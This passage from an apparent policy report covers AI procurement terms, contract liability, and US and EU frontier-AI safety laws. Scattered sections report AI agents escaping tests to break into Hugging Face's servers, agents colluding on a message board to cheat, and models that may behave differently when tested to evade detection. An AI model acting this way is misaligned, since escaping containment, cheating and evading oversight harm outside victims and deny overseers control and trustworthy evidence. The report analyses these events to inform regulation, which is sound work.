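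The airbag purchases were small but left better evidence. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, says it joined GSA in buying 5,000 Ford Tempos from the 1985 model year with driver airbags. General Motors had opposed the specification, but Ford was willing to meet it. Americans bought about 11 million cars that year, so the order was fewer than one in 2,000 of them. GSA bought another 1,500 Tempos from the 1987 model year, the Defense Department bought 300 cars, and NHTSA supported the fitting of airbags to 539 police vehicles.

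These airbags inflated in 167 crashes. NHTSA knew of none that had failed to inflate when it should have, and only two that had inflated without a crash. Neither injured anyone. Ford also offered the system to commercial fleets, according to the technical paper *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*. In 1988 Chrysler made driver airbags standard on six of its car lines (Automotive Fleet, *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags*, 1988).

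By then, carmakers also faced a federal rule that would require either airbags or automatic seat belts in all 1990 models. The rule probably did more than the government's orders to put airbags in ordinary cars. But the orders gave Ford an early customer and produced a safety record for everyone else to examine, which matters when a technology is new and critics say it will not work.

Seat belts and airbags protect the people inside the car. The 1964 law was about passenger safety, so it gave GSA no reason to ask for features that protect pedestrians.

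### What US agencies require of AI vendors

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the general rules for how federal agencies buy AI. Its memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, requires agencies to favour American AI, protect privacy and avoid depending on one supplier. Vendors may not train their commercial models on non-public government data without permission.

OMB added conditions for language models in December 2025 with M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The models must answer factual questions truthfully and must not favour a political ideology. A vendor must supply:

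- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, its data or the system built on it, which often covers training, known risks and test results
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the rules

Agencies must make compliance a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They can also ask about red teaming (adversarial testing), but the memorandum lists it only as a way to find bias. The rules do not cover national security systems.

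The Department of Energy (2026) has turned the memorandum into a contract clause. Its vendors must document known failures, test for bias and warn the department before making changes likely to affect the safety of the answers it receives. The department can withhold payment from a vendor that does not fix a violation. For "high-impact" uses, such as controlling critical infrastructure or making decisions about benefits, the department's lawyers and security staff must also approve the purchase in advance.

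The General Services Administration's (GSA) AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that vendors must use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and must tell the government within seven days if a change materially weakens safety guardrails. The government can run its own tests and suspend a model at any time. GSA planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

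The table shows whom the main federal requirements protect.

| Requirement | Source | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | M-26-04, GSA clause | Agency staff and members of the public who use the system |
| Political neutrality | M-26-04 | The same users |
| Limits on training with government data | M-25-22, GSA clause | The government, and people in its records |
| Freedom to change supplier | M-25-22 | The government |
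| Notice of weaker guardrails | GSA clause | The government, and possibly outsiders |
| Government testing, including for safety | GSA clause | Depends on what the government tests |
| Checks before high-impact uses | OMB rules, Energy Department | People affected by an agency's decisions |

The requirements in the last row give the most help to outsiders, such as people whose benefits depend on an AI system they did not choose and cannot switch away from. But most of the work falls on the agency, which has to assess and supervise its own use of the system, while the developer may only have to supply documents.

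Under the notice requirement, a vendor that removed a barrier against writing malware would have to report the change but not to restore the barrier. The government's right to test could achieve more. GSA could test whether an agent breaks into other companies' computers when it gets stuck on a task, and suspend the model if it does, but the clause does not require such a test.

These rules all concern products that the government buys, so they would not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A government could ask its suppliers how they contain their internal tests, as it already asks how they handle its data, but none of these federal rules makes that a condition of sale.

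### How much leverage a large buyer has

GSA's negotiations with the industry show that even the US government cannot simply dictate terms. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gave the government a licence to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft barred models from refusing requests on the basis of their vendors' policies, but did not require vendors to retrain them.

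*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that both terms were gone by June. The June draft was stricter about bias, requiring vendors to "ensure" neutrality instead of making commercial efforts. After more than 75 comments, GSA replaced that wording with "reasonable efforts" to be accurate. It also capped what a vendor would owe the government for the cost of shutting down the vendor's system after a termination for cause. The cap is 25% of the affected order, so a vendor with a $4 million order would owe at most $1 million.

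Many agencies buy AI through other companies rather than directly from a developer. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have been responsible for its AI provider's compliance, even though it used the provider's model under standard online terms that it could not negotiate. The final clause requires "best efforts" to vet subcontractors. A government demand will change the model only if the developer wants federal business enough to cooperate.

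Procurement terms may spread from one buyer to another. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private companies to copy GSA's approach to model changes, which gives the buyer notice, access to the new model and a chance to test it. That would protect customers from a replacement that works worse. Zava also warns companies not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

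### States and the European Union

State purchasing rules focus more on protecting the people governments make decisions about. A 2023 Connecticut law requires state agencies to assess an AI system for unlawful discrimination before they use it. California's 2024 guidelines for buying generative AI require vendors to disclose it in their bids and require state departments to assess its risks. Like the federal rules on high-impact uses, these state rules can protect residents who never use the system, but they are not designed to stop it from attacking other people's computers.

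The European Union's model contract clauses require more of suppliers. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published a revised set in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version requires the supplier to keep records, allow human oversight, protect the system against attack, and identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks to people other than the buyer.

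European buyers ask for these things largely because the clauses follow the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The clauses are optional for public bodies, but a buyer that uses them can enforce similar duties through its contract without waiting for a regulator. The clauses leave liability to the rest of the agreement, so a vendor could accept every safety duty in them and still limit what it pays for breaking one.

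### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used its purchasing power to remove a safety restriction. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

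In late 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that legislators had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

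Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He said that other vendors had never raised these concerns, and gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. Otherwise he would designate the company a *supply chain risk*, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage, or he might use emergency powers to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. These measures went much further than cancelling a contract. Anthropic told the courts that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

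Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had denied it a fair process. She found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and Anthropic had no access to Claude after the department installed it.

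On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way in the case about the second law, upholding the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses that the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

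On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings by smaller panels in three major cases since 2018.

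The Pentagon has a serious argument for wanting no vendor limits on lawful military uses. A military that builds its operations around a model needs to know the model will work, and elected governments usually decide how to fight within the law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential vendor keeps control over those uses. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions. The two sides disagree about whether being legal makes a use safe enough to sell, when the law may be older than the technology.

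Anthropic's limits were also weaker than a safeguard inside the product because they existed only in the contract, and the company could not see how the department used Claude or stop it from breaking the limits. Still, they were meant to protect people outside the sale, including Americans under surveillance and anyone an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake. The department had a strong operational reason to remove the limits, which offered it no commercial benefit.

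Judge Lin noted that the department is free to choose its vendor, so even if Anthropic wins, the department can lawfully buy from a competitor that accepts "all lawful uses". The litigation will decide what a developer risks by refusing those terms, beyond losing the contract. If the penalty includes losing customers who also work for the military, few developers will be able to ignore it.

### Contracts between companies

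Before a company buys an AI service, its security team usually sends the vendor a long questionnaire. The questions cover who can see the company's data, whether the vendor will train on it and how quickly the vendor will report a breach. Many vendors offer a certificate or an auditor's report to avoid answering the same questions for every customer. Common choices are SOC 2, an accountant's report on a vendor's controls over customer data, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The insurance-linked standard AIUC-1 can serve the same purpose.

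Certificates help safety measures spread, because a vendor that passes an audit to satisfy a bank can show the result to a small shop. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to consider how its AI affects individuals and society. But the organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers, and the auditor mainly checks whether it has a sound process for managing them, so a developer can pass without proving that its models will not deceive anyone.

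Some buyers negotiate the right to audit a vendor themselves. Large cloud companies often resist and offer an independent report instead, because letting thousands of customers inspect their systems would create risks. Banks have more success when the law supports them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to secure inspection rights in contracts for technology that supports critical functions.

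The contract also sets out who pays when something goes wrong. Besides indemnities, it usually contains a *liability cap*, which limits what one party can recover from the other. In its standard business terms of November 2023, OpenAI promised to cover customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, and customers promised to cover OpenAI against outsiders' claims about the applications they built with its models. Apart from these indemnities and cases of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, neither side could recover more than the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

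Suppose the refund company from the insurance example has signed those terms and pays OpenAI $200,000 a year. Criminals take over the company's agent and use it to attack a bank, which loses $5 million.

If the bank sues the refund company and wins, the company cannot use OpenAI's indemnity, because the claim is not about intellectual property. It could sue OpenAI for breaking the contract, but would normally recover at most $200,000, or 4% of the loss. In the notation used earlier, OpenAI's *q* is no more than 0.04.

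The bank could also sue OpenAI directly. Because the bank never agreed to the cap, it could claim the full $5 million if it proved that OpenAI was legally responsible. But OpenAI could then demand the money from the refund company, whose indemnity has no cap, and would bear the loss only if the refund company could not pay. The terms therefore move much of the cost from the company that trained the model to a smaller one that cannot retrain it.

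Intellectual property is treated differently because buyers worried about it. Copyright owners are outsiders to the sale, but in 2023 many companies feared that these owners would sue them for using AI-generated text and images. Buyers demanded protection, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all offered to cover such claims. Microsoft's offer applied only to customers that used its content filters, so it also encouraged the use of a safeguard.

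Victims of other AI harms could have the same effect on contracts if they were likely to sue the companies that use AI and win. The refund company would then have a reason to ask for an indemnity against cyberattacks, or to choose a model that is harder to hijack. A bank or a government could probably negotiate such terms, but a company paying $200,000 a year would probably have to accept whatever the developer offers.

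## Safety duties set by statute

A statute can protect people who have no contract with an AI developer, and it can take effect before anyone suffers harm. Recent laws and bills on the most capable AI models use four kinds of duty. They make developers:

- publish a *safety framework*, a document that explains how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them
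- report serious incidents to a government office
- let outside auditors inspect their records, staff and systems
- obtain approval before releasing a model

Suppose a developer discovers before release that its new agent can break into banks' computers. Under a framework duty, the developer must do what its own framework says about that ability, which might be to add safeguards or only to hold an internal discussion. An incident-reporting duty would not apply, because the agent has not attacked anyone. An auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework, and perhaps whether the framework was good enough. Only an approval rule would let someone outside the company keep the agent off the market.

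Frameworks and incident reports inform regulators and the public, but developers still choose how safe their models will be. An approval rule sets the safety standard in advance, but neither the United States nor the European Union has such a rule for general-purpose AI models.

| Law or proposal | Safety framework | Incident reports | Outside audit | Approval before release | Status in December 2026 |
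|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Within 15 days | No | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Within 72 hours | No | No | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Within 72 hours | Yearly | No | Signed in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes, for the regulator | Without undue delay | Outside evaluators in many cases | No | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
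| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yes | Within 72 hours | Yearly, and at least every six months for the largest developers | No, but the government could order an emergency stop | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
| Dario Amodei's proposal | Not listed | Promptly | Yes | The government could block a release | Published in June 2026 |

A White House executive order of June 2026 invites some developers to share their models with the federal government before release, so that officials can look for threats to national security and cybersecurity. Sharing is voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the American laws and bills.

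### Frameworks that developers write themselves

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which relied more on making developers liable for harm. Schwarcz and Wolff note that Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, described SB 53 as "more focused on transparency".

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. New York and Illinois use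 similar definitions.

The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does next, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also cover models that the developer uses only internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days.

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. This is the main thing the law added, because the leading companies already had frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in 2023, two years before Newsom signed the bill, so their existence is not evidence that the law changed anyone's conduct.

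The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging its developer's work, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

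The dispute shows how a developer might respond to the law by making its framework vaguer instead of changing its models, since vague promises are harder to break. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Rivals and journalists would notice if a company dropped an important safeguard, but they could not stop the company from doing so.

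Revenue is also a poor guide to which companies could harm outsiders. A start-up that raised $5 billion and trained a powerful agent but had no customers would not have to publish a framework under SB 53, even though its agent could escape from a test and attack somebody else's computers.

### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a *critical safety incident*, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours in ordinary cases. The definition of an incident matters more than these deadlines. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

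The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it to California as a loss of control. SB 53 also has a category of reportable incident that does not require injury, which covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. That might qualify, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting it could reasonably have argued that it did not.

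SB 53's narrow definition may be one reason why California's attorney general sued OpenAI under older, broader laws instead.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would close much of this gap. It would count any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. Every three months, large developers would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A regulator would therefore learn of a near miss like the Hugging Face break-in even if the victim never found out.

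A reporting duty covers only what the developer knows. The bill's 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer learns enough to believe an incident has probably happened. Anthropic found its three break-ins in July by searching more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Without that search, it would have had nothing to report. A duty to monitor tests and keep their logs would make incident reports much more useful.

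The EU requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and the European Commission has published a standard form (MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*).

The number of incidents developers have reported under SB 53 is not yet public. The reports are confidential, and California will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. Schwarcz and Wolff think collecting such reports is the best reason to have the law. They argue that if the United States had required companies to report cyberattacks twenty years ago, insurers and regulators would now know much more about which security measures work.

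### Who checks the developer

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of large AI developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, will require them to have an independent audit every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The rest of the law follows California's and New York's laws (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It passed the legislature with broad support, according to Edinger (*Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026).

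An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, or whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A developer with a weak framework can pass the first kind of audit every year without making its models any safer.

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside review. A *large* developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor to check that it followed its framework. The auditor's fee could not depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether the developer's precautions were adequate. This assessment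 would cover internal models as well as released ones.

The verifier would have some reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the developer would choose and pay the verifier, which would give it a reason to be lenient. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so they would risk little beyond their licence.

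The bill's standard is weaker than it sounds, because precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion catastrophe, a developer that spent $230 million on safety left a 0.1% chance of disaster, or $1 billion in expected harm. Another $230 million would have cut the expected harm to $100 million. If the model's benefits were worth $5 billion, the developer would meet the standard without the extra spending, even though that spending would reduce expected harm by about four times its cost.

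The developer would have 14 days to say what it was doing about the verifier's recommendations. The bill sets a fine for failing to respond but none for rejecting the recommendations. It leaves it to the Commerce Department to write rules on when a developer must make changes.

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop training, releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new written finding. Unlike approval before release, this power could have stopped a dangerous internal test. But the government would have to learn of the danger in time, and the attack on Hugging Face was over within days.

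### What a violation costs

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. The table compares the largest fines each law allows with that revenue.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI took to earn it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 40 minutes |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, one repeat violation | $3 million | 2 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation that lasts a year | $365 million | 10 days |
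| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover | $390 million | 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for a year | $3.65 billion | About 100 days |

Suppose that writing a framework, keeping it up to date and reporting on each new model takes ten specialists who each cost $500,000 a year, or $5 million in total. A developer that cared only about fines would not spend that much to avoid a single $1 million penalty under SB 53, even if the penalty were certain. A 1.3% chance of the EU's maximum fine would justify the spending. But a company with customers and investors to reassure will probably obey a rule this cheap whatever the fine.

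Following a safety framework can cost much more than writing one. If delaying a new model by a month for safety tests cost OpenAI a tenth of that month's revenue, the company would lose about $108 million. California would have to prove more than 100 separate violations for its fines to exceed that. The EU's maximum fine would justify the delay financially only if OpenAI expected at least a 28% chance of having to pay it.

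Schwarcz and Wolff point out that SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. For a $1 billion disaster, the fine would add at most 0.001 to *q*, the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for, and the rest of *q* would have to come from lawsuits.

The FRONTIER Act's daily fines are closer to the EU's, and they add up until the developer complies. The fine for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day, still less than a third of what OpenAI earned each day in 2025. Prison is the stronger deterrent, because anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years, and neither the company nor its insurer could take on that penalty for them.

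### The European duties

The EU AI Act requires more of developers than the American laws in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the developer of such a model to test it by trying to make it misbehave, "assess and mitigate" its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers.

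The duty to mitigate goes beyond disclosure. A developer that published an accurate account of a dangerous model and then released it unchanged could satisfy a pure transparency law but break the European one. However, the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, partly answers that question. Companies can follow the code to show that they meet their duties, and those that refuse have to show this some other way. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, promises not to release a model that fails them, and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The AI Office does not have to approve the report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google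 signed the code, and Meta refused.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer only for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, and the developer can respond to the preliminary findings before any fine. The procedures for evaluations and fines came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

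Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can take a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict a model and can go no further than fines. But Article 93, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a developer that refuses. Scannell is right in practice if a company would rather pay 3% of its turnover than withdraw its best model from the European market.

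The AI Office is also small. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety shortly before its new powers took effect. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, so the office had little more than one safety employee per company.

### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that escaped from their tests, and could open them this month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg). It has confirmed only that it asked both companies for information and is studying their answers.

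Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiry in October. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, which carry a penalty for incomplete or misleading answers (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The European Commission has been asking developers, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. It also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

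OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that a company has not yet put on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research before selling them. Many lawyers think these exclusions prevent the Commission from acting on the escapes.

The Commission has three possible replies. One is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is operating in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the law cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" around an escaped agent. But the rule on real-world testing seems meant for companies that choose to test a system on the public, and OpenAI did not choose to test its agents on Hugging Face.

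The Commission has also told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market. That reading would bring many unreleased models under the Act, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase, because a company that lets its own engineers run an experiment is not supplying anything to anyone.

The most promising argument comes from Article 55, which requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. The Commission would therefore not have to claim that an escape was a kind of sale. People familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument works best for a model that is already on the market. According to Faegre Drinker, the two models in the Hugging Face attack were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased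 model. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, it would struggle to argue that the model was only research. But most of the activity came from the unreleased model, for which the research exemption is a much stronger defence.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to settle the question now instead of deciding case by case. He told MLex that if the exemption covers escapes, legislators will have to update the Act. He also argues that the danger begins when the technology exists, whether or not it is on sale.

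Even without a fine, the inquiry has made OpenAI and Anthropic answer questions about their tests that no customer would have asked. No public evidence yet shows that either company changed how it runs those tests because of European law. The safeguards OpenAI says it has added since July could equally be a response to the lawsuits or the publicity.

### Requiring safeguards that researchers still dispute

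*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for something close to approval before release. An outside organisation, either a government agency or a private tester authorised by the government, would have to test models above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

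Amodei writes that Anthropic opposed going this far in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. In his view, a detailed law would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic supported transparency laws first, so that legislators could learn from what developers disclosed. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, and his main example is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. That evidence came from Anthropic's experience with its own model, and SB 53 had been in force for only about five months when he wrote.

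Schwarcz and Wolff were more doubtful, arguing in 2025 that regulators face many of the same problems as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. A regulator that picked the wrong ones could do lasting damage, because companies would spend money on them and might stop looking for better ones.

A law can set a result without naming a method. A regulator could require that agents in a hacking test be unable to reach the public internet, and let developers decide how to ensure this. An outside team could check compliance by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment. Hugging Face's chief executive called constant monitoring of agents' logs basic practice, so regulators could require it without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

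Other results are much harder to check. Suppose regulators test 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It blocks 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so the dangerous share of released models falls from 5% to 1.2%. Blocking 95 safe models might be justified if the danger is a catastrophe. Now suppose many of the dangerous models detect the test and behave safely during it, so the test catches only 20% of them. It still blocks 95 safe models, but 4.5% of the released ones are dangerous, compared with 5% if there were no test.

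Tests for biological or hacking knowledge are probably closer to the first case, because testers can ask a model to perform the task, although a model might deliberately do badly. A test for loss of control is closer to the second, because the danger is that a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. A single pass mark for all four of Amodei's dangers would therefore give false confidence about loss of control, the danger researchers understand least.

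Pre-release tests can themselves be dangerous. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack requires letting it try, and the Hugging Face break-in began with such a test. A law that required more hacking tests without rules for containing them could increase the danger to outsiders. Amodei's proposal includes security standards to protect model weights from theft, but the list does not mention containing models during tests.

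Officials could also misuse a power to block models. Amodei wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A federal judge found in August that the government had unlawfully punished his company, Anthropic, for criticising it. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against misuse of its emergency orders, including written reasons, a hearing within 30 days of a developer's request and review by a federal court.

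Anthropic would also gain commercially from some versions of its proposal. A fixed testing cost of $20 million would be a small expense for Anthropic but a serious one for a new competitor. The size threshold would exempt most start-ups, but not a new company trying to build a model as capable as Anthropic's.

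## Laws that limit, replace or reinforce liability

A legislature that sets safety duties for AI developers also has to decide whether victims can still sue. It can leave lawsuits alone, make them easier to win, or protect developers that follow the rules. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that help to decide between liability and regulation:

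- whether companies or the government know more about the risk
- whether companies could pay for all the harm they cause
- whether victims are likely to sue
- how much each system costs to run

Liability works best when a company understands its risks better than the government does, because the company can then choose its own precautions. AI developers usually have that advantage. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic keep foreign nationals off its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from everyone. The administration was concerned about the model's hacking abilities, and Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the problem had apparently surprised the administration. Officials may still know more than developers about some outside threats, such as which terrorist groups are looking for biological weapons.

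A developer's limited ability to pay is a reason to regulate against catastrophes, but it isn't a reason to regulate against smaller accidents. A company with $100 billion can fully compensate a hacked business. But the business may not sue, either because it never learns who attacked it or because it decides not to, as Hugging Face did.

Regulators cost money every year, whereas courts are needed only after someone is hurt. But so few companies build frontier models that inspecting them all is affordable. A draft federal bill released in June would have authorised $100 million a year for the agency in charge. By comparison, in the earlier example of a $1 trillion risk, a single developer that took no precautions left $10 billion in expected harm.

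For AI catastrophes, the developer's superior knowledge favours liability, while other considerations mostly favour regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that using both is generally better than using either alone. A regulator that cannot tell how dangerous each company is may have to set one standard for all of them, which will be too lax for the most dangerous. The threat of lawsuits gives those companies a reason to do more than the standard requires.

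### How the rules support one another

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, but the safety frameworks it makes developers publish could help an injured party win an ordinary negligence suit. Suppose a developer's framework promises constant monitoring of any agent that can hack, and one of the developer's agents attacks a bank while unmonitored. The bank could use the promise as evidence that the developer knew about the danger and had a practical way to reduce it. A jury could still decide that the promise went beyond reasonable care, because a company's own rules do not set the legal standard.

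This use of frameworks gives developers another reason to keep them vague. Bullock calls xAI's framework "barebones", with only a cursory account of how the company reduces risk. But vagueness may protect a developer less than it hopes, because a claimant could cite competitors' more detailed frameworks as evidence of what a careful company does.

Incident reports could help insurers, though less than they might expect. The FRONTIER Act, the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would keep individual reports confidential and give Congress anonymised totals from 2028. Those totals might show how often models escape, but not which developers' models they were, so an insurer could not use them to charge a careless developer more. The outside verifiers' assessments would be more useful, because the largest developers would have to publish them with sensitive details removed.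 An insurer could also ask to see the full assessment before covering a developer.

Liability can in turn make audits stricter. Under Illinois's new law, developers choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock thinks eventually only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage them from hiring lenient ones. A law that removed liability would remove that deterrent and most of the reason to buy insurance.

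### What federal law could displace

Under *preemption*, federal law displaces state law. Congress can name the state laws it wants to displace. Even where Congress did not mention preemption, courts can find it when nobody could obey both laws or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains. Most tort law is state law, so a federal AI statute could block some lawsuits without mentioning them.

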